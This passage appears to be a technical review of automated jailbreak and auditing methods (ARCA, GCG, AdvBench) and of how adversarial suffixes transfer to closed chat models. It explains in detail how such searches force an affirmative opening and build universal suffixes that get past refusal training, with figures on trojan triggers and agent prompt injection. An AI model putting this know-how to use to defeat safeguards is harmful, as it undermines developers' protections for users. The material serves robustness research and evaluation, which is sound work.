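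Jones and colleagues used 32 random gradients, a shortlist of 32 and at most 50 cycles. A four-token prompt with a three-token output has seven positions, so a full run makes at most 350 replacements and about 11,200 exact tests. Testing the whole vocabulary for each replacement would take 17.6 million tests. On one graphics processor, ARCA took about two to twelve seconds on average to find a correct pair, depending on the output's length.

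### Results on GPT-2 and GPT-J

The experiments used GPT-2 large, with 762 million parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. Both are old and small by current standards, and they were trained only to predict text, so the search didn't have to overcome refusals. The results show how well the search works, but they are little evidence of how well a modern chat model would resist it.

To test the fixed-output case, Jones and colleagues took comments from CivilComments, a dataset of 1.8 million comments on online news articles with ratings by human annotators. They kept comments of one to three tokens that at least half of the annotators considered toxic, which left 68 targets of one token, 332 of two and 592 of three. For each target they ran ARCA, AutoPrompt and GBDA five times with prompts of two to eight tokens.

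On three-token targets, every method failed more often than it succeeded. Some of those failures may have been unavoidable, because some targets may have no prompt that produces them under greedy decoding. Jones and colleagues therefore also reported a normalised success rate, which counts only the targets that at least one run of at least one method reached. On GPT-2 with three-token targets, the normalised rate was 58% for ARCA, 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA. This rate is fair for comparing the three methods, but it overstates how often each one succeeds on reachable targets, because it leaves out any that every run missed. If twice as many targets were reachable as were reached, each method's success rate on reachable targets would be half its normalised rate.

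*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* also searches for prompts that the models complete with the name of one of the 100 US senators in office in October 2022. One version of the search allows any token in the prompt, and a second allows only lower-case tokens because many of the nonsensical prompts were lists of capitalised words.

| Average success, senators' names | ARCA | AutoPrompt |
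|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, any tokens | 72% | 58% |
| GPT-2, lower case only | 55% | 30% |
| GPT-J, any tokens | 58% | 50% |
| GPT-J, lower case only | 41% | 26% |

GBDA never exceeded 5%. With AutoPrompt, ARCA's lead was larger when the search had fewer tokens to choose from, on both models.

The output stayed fixed in all these tests, so the autoregressive term played no part. ARCA's advantage over AutoPrompt came from averaging the gradients, which alone doubled the normalised success rate on the three-token comments. Longer running time doesn't explain the advantage, since Jones and colleagues report that ARCA was consistently much faster.

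Jones and colleagues also let the search choose the output, looking for harmless prompts with toxic outputs. They ran 200 random restarts on each model, with prompts one token shorter than the output, equally long and one token longer. ARCA found valid pairs at every length on both models. AutoPrompt never found one that met the toxicity constraints, because it had no way to choose output tokens that the model was likely to write, and a shortlist of 32 out of 50,257 tokens is too small to include them by chance. Only ARCA succeeded again when the search was for French or German prompts with English outputs, though it failed more often than it had with toxicity. Jones and colleagues suspect that such prompts are harder to find.

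Some of the prompts ARCA found for senators' names show what an evaluator might learn from reversing a model. GPT-2 completed "Oklahoma Senator" with John Cornyn, who represents Texas, and "Florida governor" with Rick Scott, who no longer held that office. Both prompts are short and ordinary, and the search was useful because it found them without anyone having to think of them first.

### Getting readable prompts

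Most of what ARCA returns from these objectives is much stranger than "Florida governor". A gibberish prompt shows that the model can produce the output, but a developer learns little from it about which users might run into the problem. Jones and colleagues made two additions to the objective when they wanted readable prompts.

One is a perplexity term, which they took from GBDA:

*φ*₍perp₎(*x*) = (1 / (*m* − 1)) × Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁), summed from *i* = 2 to *m*

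This is the average log-probability of each prompt token given the tokens before it, according to the model under audit. Perplexity falls as the average rises, so the term rewards prompts to which the model assigns high probability. It competes with the rest of the objective, and no single weight suits every target. Jones and colleagues tried weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 for fixed outputs, and 0, 0.3 and 0.6 for free outputs.

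The other addition is a fixed prefix. The evaluator chooses the first few words, such as "She said" or "Did you hear that", and the program searches only for the words that follow. A prefix also lets the evaluator choose the subject. With prefixes of the form "[celebrity] is a", ARCA found hundreds of prompts that GPT-2 completed with abusive statements about well-known people. Even these prompts seldom read like sentences a person would write. They are usually a normal opening followed by two or three loosely related words. The paper's most striking examples were hand-picked.

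Prompts were also more natural for GPT-J, the larger model, than for GPT-2, even without a perplexity term. Jones and colleagues used GPT-3 to measure the log-perplexity of 100 prompts of each length from two to eight tokens for each model. The GPT-J prompts scored 1.8 points lower on average. They take this as a sign that the method will improve as models do, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and these two differ in training data as well as size. In a small test, some of the GPT-2 prompts also drew toxic text from GPT-3.

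### What ARCA leaves out

Jones and colleagues list several limits of ARCA. It requires white-box access and can't certify that a failure is absent. The lengths of the prompt and the output are fixed, so a search over eight-word prompts misses a failure that takes nine words to trigger. The objective also has to describe the failure through a single prompt and a single output, which excludes failures such as a conversation that goes wrong gradually over many turns, or a model that gives two users different answers to the same question when each answer looks acceptable by itself.

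Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that a faithful objective can be hard to write, as the French prompts suggest. Adapting ARCA to a new behaviour takes only a new *φ*, with no retraining, which they count among its main strengths. But if *φ* is bad, someone has to read the resulting pairs afterwards and decide which are failures.

### Later work on reversing models

Researchers have since developed the fixed-output case in its own right, under the name of inversion. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, credit the ARCA paper as the first proposal to audit a language model this way, and extend its formulation. Their method, SODA, looks for the particular prompt that produced a given output, not just any prompt that would. When only the text of the output is available, it minimises

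Σ (highest next-token probability − probability of the target token), summed over the output's positions

This loss measures the greedy constraint directly. It is 0 for the three-token output with a total probability of 0.064, because each token is the model's top choice, and 0.1 for the output with a probability of 0.45. Ranking by log *p*(*o* | *x*) put the two outputs in the opposite order.

Skapars and colleagues tested how well several methods could recover random prompts of one to ten tokens from the output of a model with 33 million parameters. Given 25 tokens of output text, SODA recovered the exact prompt 3.6% of the time, GCG 1.7% and ARCA 1.6%. Given the full set of next-token scores for a single output token, they succeeded 79.5%, 11.8% and 10.1% of the time. When only the text is available, many prompts fit it equally well, so recovering the right one is largely luck. That is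 a serious problem for somebody trying to establish where a text came from, but an evaluator who only wants to know whether the model can produce the text may be satisfied with any prompt that fits.

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, made the distinction plain. Its organisers gave competitors models with hidden triggers, each a phrase that made the model write a particular harmful string, and told them the strings but not the phrases. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports one competitor's results. In the best run, GCG scored 0.987 out of 1 for finding prompts that produced the strings, but only 0.167 for matching the planted phrases. Randomly drawn sentences scored about 0.14 on matching through accidental overlap. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, found the same gap across the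 competition's methods. Exact recovery is sometimes possible, since SODA recovered six triggers exactly in preliminary tests on a public model with planted triggers. But a prompt that produces the right output is poor evidence of what anyone else would write to get it.

### Later work on open-ended outputs

Few later methods search over prompt and output tokens the way ARCA does, but some pursue the same aim differently. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) trains a second language model to write the prompts. The second model first learns from examples made for the model under audit. Further training then rewards it for prompts that give the desired output a higher log-probability under the audited model, which is the log *p*(*o* | *x*) term in ARCA's objective. The evaluator can specify an exact string or describe the behaviour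 in writing, and so doesn't have to reduce it to a sum of word scores.

Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, apply optimisation to both sides of a conversation. Their method, WILT, extends BLOOM, an auditing program in which one language model invents scenarios, plays the user for several turns and grades the resulting transcripts from 0 to 10. On the prompt side, WILT has that auditor model revise its strategy after seeing how earlier attempts scored. On the output side, it changes how the program samples the replies of the model under audit. For each possible next token *v*, it computes

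log *p*(*v*) + *β* log *q*(*v*)

where *p* is the model's normal probability and *q* is the same model's probability when it has instructions to show the behaviour. The program then samples from the resulting distribution. WILT comes from a different line of work, on steering text generation, yet the sum resembles ARCA's. Dividing ARCA's objective by *λ* gives log *p*(*o* | *x*) + *φ*(*x*, *o*)/*λ*, so log *q* stands where *φ* stood and *β* does the job of 1/*λ*.

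One of the behaviours tested, bringing up goblins in an unrelated conversation, was harmless. Suppose that in a conversation about baking, *p* is 0.5 for "oven" and 0.001 for "goblin", while *q* is 0.01 for "oven" and 0.6 for "goblin". Between these two words, normal sampling picks "goblin" 0.2% of the time. That rises to about 11% with *β* = 1 and about 88% with *β* = 2. To keep replies plausible, WILT also excludes any token whose normal probability is below a set threshold.

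Skapars and Manino tested four open models with roughly 3 to 5 billion parameters on eight behaviours, and WILT scored higher than BLOOM in 30 of the 32 combinations. Their most detailed comparison tested whether Qwen3.5-4B would encourage self-harm, and gave every method the same computing time. Taking the best of several ordinary BLOOM attempts gave an average grade of 51%. Revising the auditor's strategy raised this to 66.2%, steering the output raised it to 99.5%, and doing both raised it to 100%. Two methods that optimise the wording of the auditor's message token by token reached only 31.7% and 33.5%, less than the repeated BLOOM attempts. In this setting, steering the output produced most of the gain. A language model assigned the grades, which also helped select the transcripts, so these percentages aren't failure rates.

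The two methods also differ in what their results show. ARCA returns a prompt and output only after confirming that the unmodified model writes that output under greedy decoding. WILT returns a reply that the program helped to write, and each token can be plausible even though the behaviour as a whole is rare. Skapars and Manino measured the difference by counting how many ordinary samples it took to match the grade of one steered reply. The number ranged from 11 to 898 over six combinations of model and behaviour, with a median of 48.5, and the replies that ordinary sampling eventually found were not the ones that steering had produced.

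## GCG: one suffix for many requests

ARCA's experiments involved no refusals. Chat models that refuse are harder to search, and according to Zou and colleagues, even the best automatic methods before GCG often struggled against them. ARCA can search over outputs as well as prompts, but GCG uses a fixed target output, as AutoPrompt does. GCG also changes only the suffix, leaving the user's request intact.

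### An opening instead of an answer

A user might type "Write a limerick about a teapot" to a chat model that its developers have trained to decline all requests for verse. The chat software adds general instructions before the request and a marker after it to show where the answer begins, and the model reads all of this text. The user controls only the text between the instructions and the marker, so the suffix goes after the request and before the marker.

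GCG's target is an opening that agrees to the request and repeats it, in this case "Sure, here is a limerick about a teapot:". The search minimises the negative log-probability of that opening:

loss = −log *p*(opening | request + suffix)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 13.8 when the opening has a probability of one in a million, 11.5 at one in 100,000, and 0 when the opening is certain. The loss is ARCA's log *p*(*o* | *x*) with the sign reversed and the output fixed.

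Zou and colleagues give two reasons for not using a complete answer as the target. First, any particular limerick is one of many acceptable ones, and probably not one the model would write, so the search would waste effort on forcing its exact wording. Second, a complete answer fits only one request. A suffix that makes the model recite a particular poem about a teapot doesn't help with a request for a haiku about snow, whereas an opening can follow the same pattern for every request. The method relies on the model usually going on to answer once it has begun to agree, and a later section discusses why this happens so often.

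A shorter target would be easier to reach, and earlier work on models that also accept images had found that targeting the first token of the answer was often enough. With text alone, the search could find a suffix that makes "Sure" a likely first word by replacing the user's request with an easier one, such as "Never mind, tell me a joke". Repeating the original request in the opening makes such a suffix much less effective at producing the target.

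The loss still measures nothing after the colon. If the model writes the opening and then declines, or produces five lines that don't rhyme, the loss is the same as for a good limerick. The loss may also stay high when the model does what the user asked but opens differently from the target, as in "Of course! There once was a teapot of tin". The search may then discard a suffix that works. A person or an automated judge therefore has to check the replies separately.

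The loss is a good measure for comparing search methods. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, ranked 14 methods by the loss they reached, then by how harmful a judge model rated the resulting replies. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90. This result is about averages over many runs, so it doesn't show that any one suffix with a low loss will work.

GCG's search procedure does not depend on this loss. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used GCG on a reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train a chat model towards the better ones. The questions were harmless, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and no refusal was involved. GCG optimised the answer instead of the prompt, searching for the replies of two or three tokens with the highest and lowest scores. Many of the highest-scoring replies were ungrammatical.

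### One step of the search

The suffix has 20 tokens in the main experiments. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 ways to replace a single token in the suffix. One step of GCG goes as follows.

1. The program runs the model on the request, the current suffix and the target opening, and computes the gradient of the loss at all 20 positions.
2. At each position it ranks the vocabulary by estimated improvement, as HotFlip does, and shortlists the top 256 tokens. This leaves 5,120 candidate replacements.
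3. It draws 512 of these at random. Each gives a copy of the suffix with one token changed.
4. It computes the exact loss for all 512 copies, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and returns to the first stage.

Each step therefore tests 0.08% of the possible replacements. A full run of 500 steps makes 256,000 exact evaluations, fewer than the 640,000 needed to test every replacement in a single step.

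The random draw spreads the tests over the whole suffix. If the program instead tested the 512 candidates with the highest estimates, most of them might come from one or two positions with steep gradients, where the estimates may be badly wrong. The method's pseudocode doesn't compare the best candidate with the current suffix, so the loss can rise from one step to the next, just as ARCA's score can fall.

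A 20-token string is also more likely than a universal trigger of three to six tokens to be split into different tokens when its text is tokenised again. The version of GCG that Ben-Tov and Sharif tested discards candidates whose tokens would change when converted to text and back.

Shin and colleagues' AutoPrompt, unlike GCG, tests replacements at only one position per step. Zou and colleagues call this difference "seemingly minor" but found that it had a surprisingly large effect, even when both methods tested the same number of replacements.

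Suppose, for example, that at one step of the search only four of the 20 positions offer any improvement, and that at each of those four, ten of the 256 shortlisted tokens would lower the loss. If AutoPrompt picks its position at random, then 80% of the time it picks one where no test can lower the loss. GCG has 40 useful candidates among its 5,120, and a random draw of 512 will include at least one of them about 98% of the time. When nearly every position offers an improvement, AutoPrompt loses much less by choosing a single position first. The two methods should therefore perform similarly on easy targets and differ on hard ones.

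The settings of the comparison may also have contributed. Both methods shortlisted 256 tokens per position and ran 512 tests per step. AutoPrompt worked on only one position per step, so it had at most 256 different replacements to test, and at least half its tests were repeats.

Zou and colleagues suggested that a version of ARCA that considers every position at once would probably do even better, but they used the simpler method.

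### From one request to many

The search so far produces a suffix for the teapot limerick. To find a universal suffix, the evaluator collects several requests, gives each its own opening, and looks for one suffix that lowers the total loss:

minimise over suffixes: the sum, over requests *j*, of −log *p*(opening*ⱼ* | request*ⱼ* + suffix)

Wallace and colleagues had similarly averaged the loss over many inputs to find universal triggers. GCG computes a gradient for each request, limits its length to 1, and adds the gradients together before ranking the vocabulary. The limit prevents one request with a very steep loss from determining the whole shortlist. GCG then tests each candidate on all the requests and keeps the one with the lowest total loss.

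Because the program compares total loss, it can choose a replacement that makes one request worse. Suppose one replacement lowers the limerick's loss by 3 and raises the haiku's by 1, while another lowers both by 0.9. The program chooses the first, because it lowers the total by 2 rather than 1.8, even though the second improves both.

The search begins with the first request alone and adds the next only when the suffix succeeds on all those already included. Zou and colleagues found that this worked better than optimising for every request from the start. They don't explain why, but a plausible reason is that the gradients for many unsolved requests point in different directions, while a suffix that already produces limericks probably makes haiku more likely too.

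With 25 requests, each candidate needs 25 evaluations, so a run of 500 steps could take up to 6.4 million evaluations. It takes fewer because the early steps involve only a few requests. Twenty-five separate runs would take the full 6.4 million, and each would produce a suffix optimised for a single request. An evaluator can try the universal suffix on a new request without further search.

The sum can also run over several models that share a tokeniser. This mainly affects whether a suffix works on models outside the search, which the next section covers.

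### AdvBench

To test GCG, Zou and colleagues built a two-part benchmark called AdvBench. The first part has 500 harmful strings, such as threats and false claims, which are 3 to 44 tokens long and 16 on average. A search succeeds if the model writes the target string exactly. The second part has 500 harmful requests on the same themes, and a search succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply. A person sometimes has to judge whether it did.

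The researchers wrote 100 of the strings and 50 of the requests by hand. They then repeatedly showed five examples to a chat model without safety training and asked it for ten more. Most requests in AdvBench therefore come from one model imitating a small set of examples. When a suffix found on some of these requests works on others, it has generalised only to rather similar requests, and its success rate might be lower on a different kind.

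The two parts also test different abilities. For a harmful string, the 20 optimised tokens are the user's whole message. The ARCA experiments had a rule against reusing the target's words in the prompt, but Zou and colleagues describe no such rule, so in some successes the model may just be copying. For a harmful request, the tokens are a suffix added to the request, which stays unchanged.

### Results on two open models

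The white-box experiments used Vicuna-7B, an open chat model trained partly on ChatGPT's replies, and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. GCG, AutoPrompt, PEZ and GBDA each optimised 20 tokens for 500 steps. PEZ and GBDA also ran 16 searches in parallel for each target and kept the best. The table below gives attack success rates from 2023. Both models are small and developers have long since replaced them, so these rates are better evidence about the search methods than about today's chat models.

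| Model and method | Exact strings (100 strings) | One suffix per request (100 requests) | Universal suffix, training requests (25) | Universal suffix, held-out requests (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, GBDA | 0% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| Vicuna, PEZ | 0% | 11% | 4% | 3% |
| Vicuna, AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Vicuna, GCG | 88% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama-2, GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
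| Llama-2, PEZ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Llama-2, AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 36% | 35% |
| Llama-2, GCG | 57% | 56% | 88% | 84% |

(For GCG on Llama-2's exact strings, one passage of the paper gives 55% instead of the table's 57%.)

The two methods that search a continuous space between tokens failed almost completely, much as GBDA had in the ARCA experiments. AutoPrompt and GCG both succeeded on 98% of held-out requests with Vicuna, but on Llama-2 AutoPrompt succeeded on only 35%, compared with 84% for GCG. Testing only Vicuna would have suggested that the choice between these two methods hardly mattered.

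GCG was better than AutoPrompt at eliciting exact strings on both models. On Llama-2, GCG succeeded 57% of the time and AutoPrompt 3%, though the difference in their average losses, 0.3 and 0.9, looks modest by comparison. A search succeeds only if the model writes the whole string correctly, so getting fifteen of sixteen tokens right counts as a failure. A somewhat better optimiser can therefore turn many near misses into successes.

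In 2023, AutoPrompt made Llama-2 write a chosen harmful string in 3 of 100 attempts, while GCG, a better search method, succeeded in 57. A developer who relied on AutoPrompt would therefore have overestimated the model's robustness.

### Why one suffix beat a hundred

In the last row of the table, GCG succeeded on 56% of requests to Llama-2 when it optimised a separate suffix for each one. A single suffix optimised for 25 requests at once succeeded on 88% of them, and on 84% of requests not used in the optimisation. This is odd because each individual search could in principle have found the shared suffix, so tailored suffixes should do at least as well.

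Random variation in which requests were chosen is unlikely to explain this. The 88% is a rough estimate, based on 22 out of 25 requests, but the 84% comes from 100. The gap of 28 percentage points would be more than four times the standard error if the two sets of 100 were equally hard, but they may not have been. The 84% also comes from only one suffix from one run, so a lucky run would raise the whole figure, whereas luck averages out over 100 individual runs.

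GCG's results depend partly on chance. In a test with a harmless target, Cardoso and colleagues ran it several times from the same starting prompt to activate a feature inside a language model. The runs differed only in which candidates the program drew at random, yet their final scores typically differed by 20% of the strongest activation known from ordinary text. If searches against Llama-2 vary as much, some of the 44 failures were probably runs that got stuck on requests where another run would have succeeded.

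Adding requests one at a time may also help the universal search escape such dead ends. An individual search for a difficult request starts from an arbitrary string, and the opening may be so improbable after that string that no single replacement makes much difference. In the universal search, the same request may be added only after the suffix has begun to work on easier ones. Ben-Tov and Sharif found some support for this on a newer model, Gemma-3-12B. Starting from a prompt that already worked, rather than random tokens, more than doubled the median success of the resulting suffixes on other requests, although the results varied more between runs.

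A third possibility is that the loss over many requests favours suffixes that make the model more willing in general. A suffix for one request can produce the target opening through a trick that depends on that request's wording, and the model may then refuse in the next sentence. Such a trick is unlikely to lower the loss on 25 differently worded requests, so the shared suffix has to work through something the requests have in common. General willingness is more likely to last past the opening.

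AutoPrompt's results count against any explanation in which sharing a suffix helps by itself. On Llama-2, its success rate fell from 45% with individual suffixes to 36% and 35% with a universal one. That drop is small enough to be chance, but the results show no sign of a gain. Perhaps a shared suffix generalises better but is harder to optimise, so sharing only helps a search as good as GCG. AutoPrompt may seldom have solved enough of the first requests to help with the later ones.

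Zou and colleagues don't establish why the individual searches failed. Repeating the failed searches from several starting points would show how many failures were due to bad luck, and counting the failures in which the model wrote the target opening would show how many were due to the loss. Whatever the cause, Llama-2 could not be trusted to refuse the 44 requests on which the individual search failed.

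### What later work changed

GCG is still a standard method, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reproduces its 2023 pseudocode. Much of the later work has tried to make the search more reliable or reduce the compute it needs, and some has changed how researchers explain why the search works.

GCG's running time depends partly on how it is programmed. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared their own version with a widely used one on Gemma-3-12B. With the same algorithm, identical settings and 500 steps, the two reached about the same loss, but one took 60 minutes per run and the other took 149.

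Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, removed the backward pass. They fitted a linear formula that predicts the gradient from numbers the model has already computed on its forward pass, and used the prediction to draw up the shortlists. They still used exact losses to choose which replacement to keep. The search ran roughly 1.5 to 3 times as fast, with about the same success rate. The formula has to be fitted again for each model and type of request. The speedup must also depend on the number of tests per step, because with 512 tests the forward passes take most of the time.

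A predicted gradient does as well as a real one, which suggests that the ranking need not be very accurate. Cardoso and colleagues measured its accuracy by taking candidates from a shortlist of 1,024 tokens and recording the gradient rank of each one that improved the score. Improvements came almost equally often from every part of the shortlist, though the largest ones came disproportionately from the top. When they instead drew candidates from the model's own next-token predictions, they found many tokens that improved the score, mostly punctuation and formatting, that the gradient had ranked near the bottom of the vocabulary. So the gradient occasionally identifies a very good replacement, but otherwise it is not much better than choosing at random from the shortlist.

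Researchers had published many variants of GCG, each reported to beat the others, but had tested them on different models and with different amounts of computing. Ben-Tov and Sharif's *TROPT* comparison gave 14 methods the same amount of computing, roughly that of one original GCG run, and tested them on 15 harmful requests and four open models released between 2024 and 2026. Each method's rank is its average position by final loss, where 1 is best, and differences in rank below about 1.5 could be chance.

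| Method | Average rank of 14 | Main difference from GCG |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | about 3 | Small changes to how it draws candidates |
| MAC | about 3.5 | Combines the gradient with those of earlier steps |
| GCG | about 4.5 | None |
| RAL | about 5 | Replaces the gradient with random numbers |

HotFlip, which never checks its estimates, came last by a wide margin. PAL was significantly better than GCG, although its changes to GCG are slight. MAC's approach makes sense if the gradient is noisy, because errors that differ from step to step partly cancel.

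RAL's result is surprising because RAL is a version of PAL with no gradient, yet it roughly equals GCG. This doesn't show that gradients are useless, since RAL tests only 32 replacements per step where GCG tests 512, and so takes many more steps for the same amount of computing. PAL, which does use the gradient, also beats RAL by about two ranks. But exact testing evidently accounts for much of the search's success, and a search of this kind needs less access than the 2023 experiments implied, since RAL requires the probabilities of the target text but not the model's weights.

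GCG can fail on a hard problem even with more compute. Skapars and colleagues ran it for 700 steps with 700 candidates per step, about 490,700 forward passes and nearly twice the original budget, and it still seldom recovered the exact prompt from the output text. The starting point also affects the result. In the feature experiments of Cardoso and colleagues, starting from text written by a language model led to a better result than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons, an advantage too small to make any single run dependable.

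The affirmative opening has held up less well than the search. Ben-Tov and Sharif kept the optimiser fixed, varied one other part of the method at a time on Gemma-3-12B, and tested each suffix on 100 requests not used in the search. New loss formulas brought no consistent gain. Replacing the standard opening with wording closer to what the model would write if it complied raised the median success rate by more than half. They conclude that the usual target is "itself a bottleneck". A given model may hardly ever write "Sure, here is", which is the same objection that Zou and colleagues had raised to using full answers as targets.

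On newer models, plain GCG gives very uneven results. Ciosek and colleagues compared it with a suffix of random tokens on HarmBench, a later collection of harmful requests. On Qwen2.5-3B (2024), GCG succeeded on 49.4% of requests and the random suffix on 5.9%. On Qwen3-4B (2025), GCG succeeded on 5.0%. On a Llama-2 model of the same size as the one in the 2023 experiments, GCG succeeded on 17.2% and the random suffix on 8.1%, so GCG's search accounted for only about half of its success rate.

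The 17.2% is far below the 56% that Zou and colleagues reported for individual suffixes, but the requests, judges and search settings all differed, and nothing suggests that the model had become safer. The 5.0% for Qwen3-4B is also hard to interpret, because either a robust model or a badly matched search would produce it. Ben-Tov and Sharif note that researchers have begun to use AI agents to look for better optimisers, so a low rate measured with the original GCG may soon be an even poorer guide to what a thorough search would find.

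## Whether a prompt found on one model works on another

ARCA and GCG require white-box access, which developers of closed models don't give to outsiders, so an outside evaluator has to run the search on an open model and try the resulting prompts on the closed one. A prompt transfers if it also works on a model that wasn't used in the search. Jones and colleagues add that transfer matters when searching a large model directly would take too much computing, even for someone who has the weights.

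"Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization" tested this on a small scale with ARCA. It took 100 three-token prompts that made GPT-2 write a two-token toxic comment and gave them to GPT-3, a larger model available only through OpenAI's API. GPT-3 began with the same token as GPT-2 for half of the prompts, and wrote something toxic for a fifth. Zou and colleagues later cited this as transfer of roughly half the prompts, but the relevant figure for an auditor looking for toxic text is a fifth. That figure also needs to be compared with how often GPT-3 writes something toxic after similar unoptimised prompts.

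### GCG suffixes on closed models

For GCG, Zou and colleagues ran a much larger test. They optimised two suffixes on the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna together, and a third on those two models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. Each search used 25 harmful requests. They then added the suffixes to 388 other requests and sent the combined prompts to five closed models.

| What the researchers sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM-2 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
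|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request with a simple handwritten addition | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 31.7% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 36.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% |
| Any of several suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 2.1% |

The paper reports its best-known results inconsistently. The text gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, the table gives 86.6% and 46.9%, and the introduction gives "up to 84%" for the two together. The conclusion is the same with any of these figures, but none is exact.

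The last row counts a request as a success if at least one suffix works, so it applies to an attacker who can try them all. No single suffix from the searches did nearly as well. On GPT-4, the suffixes often succeeded on the same requests. Two suffixes with the individual rates measured on GPT-4, 34.5% and 29.1%, would together reach about 54% if their successes were independent, but the whole set reached only 46.9%. Some requests were evidently easier to get through than others, whichever suffix was used.

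PaLM-2's figures aren't comparable with the rest. The researchers set the GPT and Claude models to give one fixed answer to each prompt, but they sampled eight answers from PaLM-2 and counted a success if any of the eight complied. If every request had the same chance of drawing a compliant answer, a 5.4% chance per answer would be enough to produce the 36.1% in the table.

Claude 2 complied with about eight of the 388 requests. Zou and colleagues warn that Claude's chat interface seemed to filter some requests before the model saw them, so a low rate in that interface may partly reflect the filter.

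Open models not used in the search were often easier to attack. The suffixes succeeded nearly every time on several of them, but markedly less often on ChatGLM-6B. They also transferred between models that divide text into different tokens, which is surprising because the method chooses tokens one by one.

### Overfitting to the source model

Optimising a suffix for longer can make it transfer less well. In one run, Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on the four Vicuna and Guanaco models and tested it on closed models as it changed. Transfer rose in the first half of the run, while the loss fell steeply, then declined in the second half as the loss levelled off.

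They suspect overfitting, in which the search begins to exploit peculiarities of the source models, the ones it runs on. In the teapot limerick example, suppose an early replacement lowers the loss by 2 on the source model and by 1.5 on a closed model. Much later, swapping this token for another might lower the source loss by a further 0.1 but raise the closed model's loss by 0.8. The program makes the swap because it computes only the source loss. After many such swaps, the suffix fits the source model slightly better and other models worse.

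The suffixes in the table had the lowest loss after 500 steps. If the curve is typical, the same runs probably produced suffixes earlier that transferred better. But the curve comes from a single run, and results from GCG vary a lot between runs.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports results that fit the same explanation. It studies attacks on AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, through instructions planted in the material they read. The researchers optimised suffixes on the small open model Qwen3-4B, then tried them on the larger Qwen3-32B. Suffixes optimised for a single task succeeded 61.3% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 24.7% on Qwen3-32B, keeping about two fifths of their success. Universal suffixes succeeded less often on Qwen3-4B, at 47.5%, but kept about three quarters of their success, reaching 36.0% on Qwen3-32B. Optimising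 a suffix to work across tasks stops it from relying on the details of one task, and may also stop it from relying on the details of one model.

### Models trained on another model's answers

The suffixes worked much better on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2, and overfitting doesn't explain the gap. Zou and colleagues suggest the reason is that the suffixes were optimised on Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's replies and so is in some sense a distilled copy of GPT-3.5. Research on image classifiers had already found that attacks transfer well between a model and its distilled copies. If so, the lower rates on GPT-4 and Claude 2 don't show that newer models are more robust, since they may only reflect that Vicuna resembles those models less.

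The obvious test of this explanation is to train an open model on Claude's answers and see whether suffixes optimised on that model work better on Claude. The researchers optimised a suffix on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs, and it transferred better than suffixes from their other sources. But they report its average result over a group of closed models, which doesn't show whether the gain was on Claude in particular, as the explanation predicts.

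Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested the idea more directly in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. In each of three pairs of open models from different families, they trained one model on the other's answers to 52,000 harmless requests, mixed with some of its own refusals so that it would still decline harmful requests. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse, then transferred better from the retrained model to the model it had imitated. This held for a fixed collection of jailbreaks and for new ones optimised on the retrained model. Since the imitated model had supplied no answers to harmful requests, the retrained model can't have learned that model's specific failures from examples.

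Angell and colleagues think the training worked by making the two models represent text more similarly. To measure this, they gave both models 10,000 harmless prompts and, for each prompt, listed the 100 others that each model represents most similarly to it. The score is the number of prompts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lists share 50 prompts, the score is 50 out of 150, or a third.

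They compared 20 open models on 10,329 jailbreak prompts, with ten answers to each. The more alike two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, but prompts also transferred well between some dissimilar models. The prompts came from 33 jailbreak strategies, so these findings aren't specific to GCG suffixes.

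A looser explanation is that all these models share some weaknesses because they learned from similar text. Zou and colleagues offer it for the transfer to Claude and Google's Bard, whose training probably differed substantially from Vicuna's. It may well be true, but it is hard to test because it predicts some transfer between almost any two models, but not how much.

### Tests on more models

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) questioned whether transfer is as general as the 2023 results suggested. They optimised 63 suffixes with GCG, three for each of 21 models or groups of models, and tested transfer among 13 open models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

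For the open models, Meade and colleagues first tested suffixes found on the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco as in the original study. The suffixes worked on some models, such as MPT-7B-Chat. To measure the gain from a suffix, they subtracted the success rate without it from the rate with it, and counted any fall as zero. The average gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, which means that no suffix raised the success rate on those models. But they used only 25 requests, and could easily have missed a gain smaller than one request in 25.

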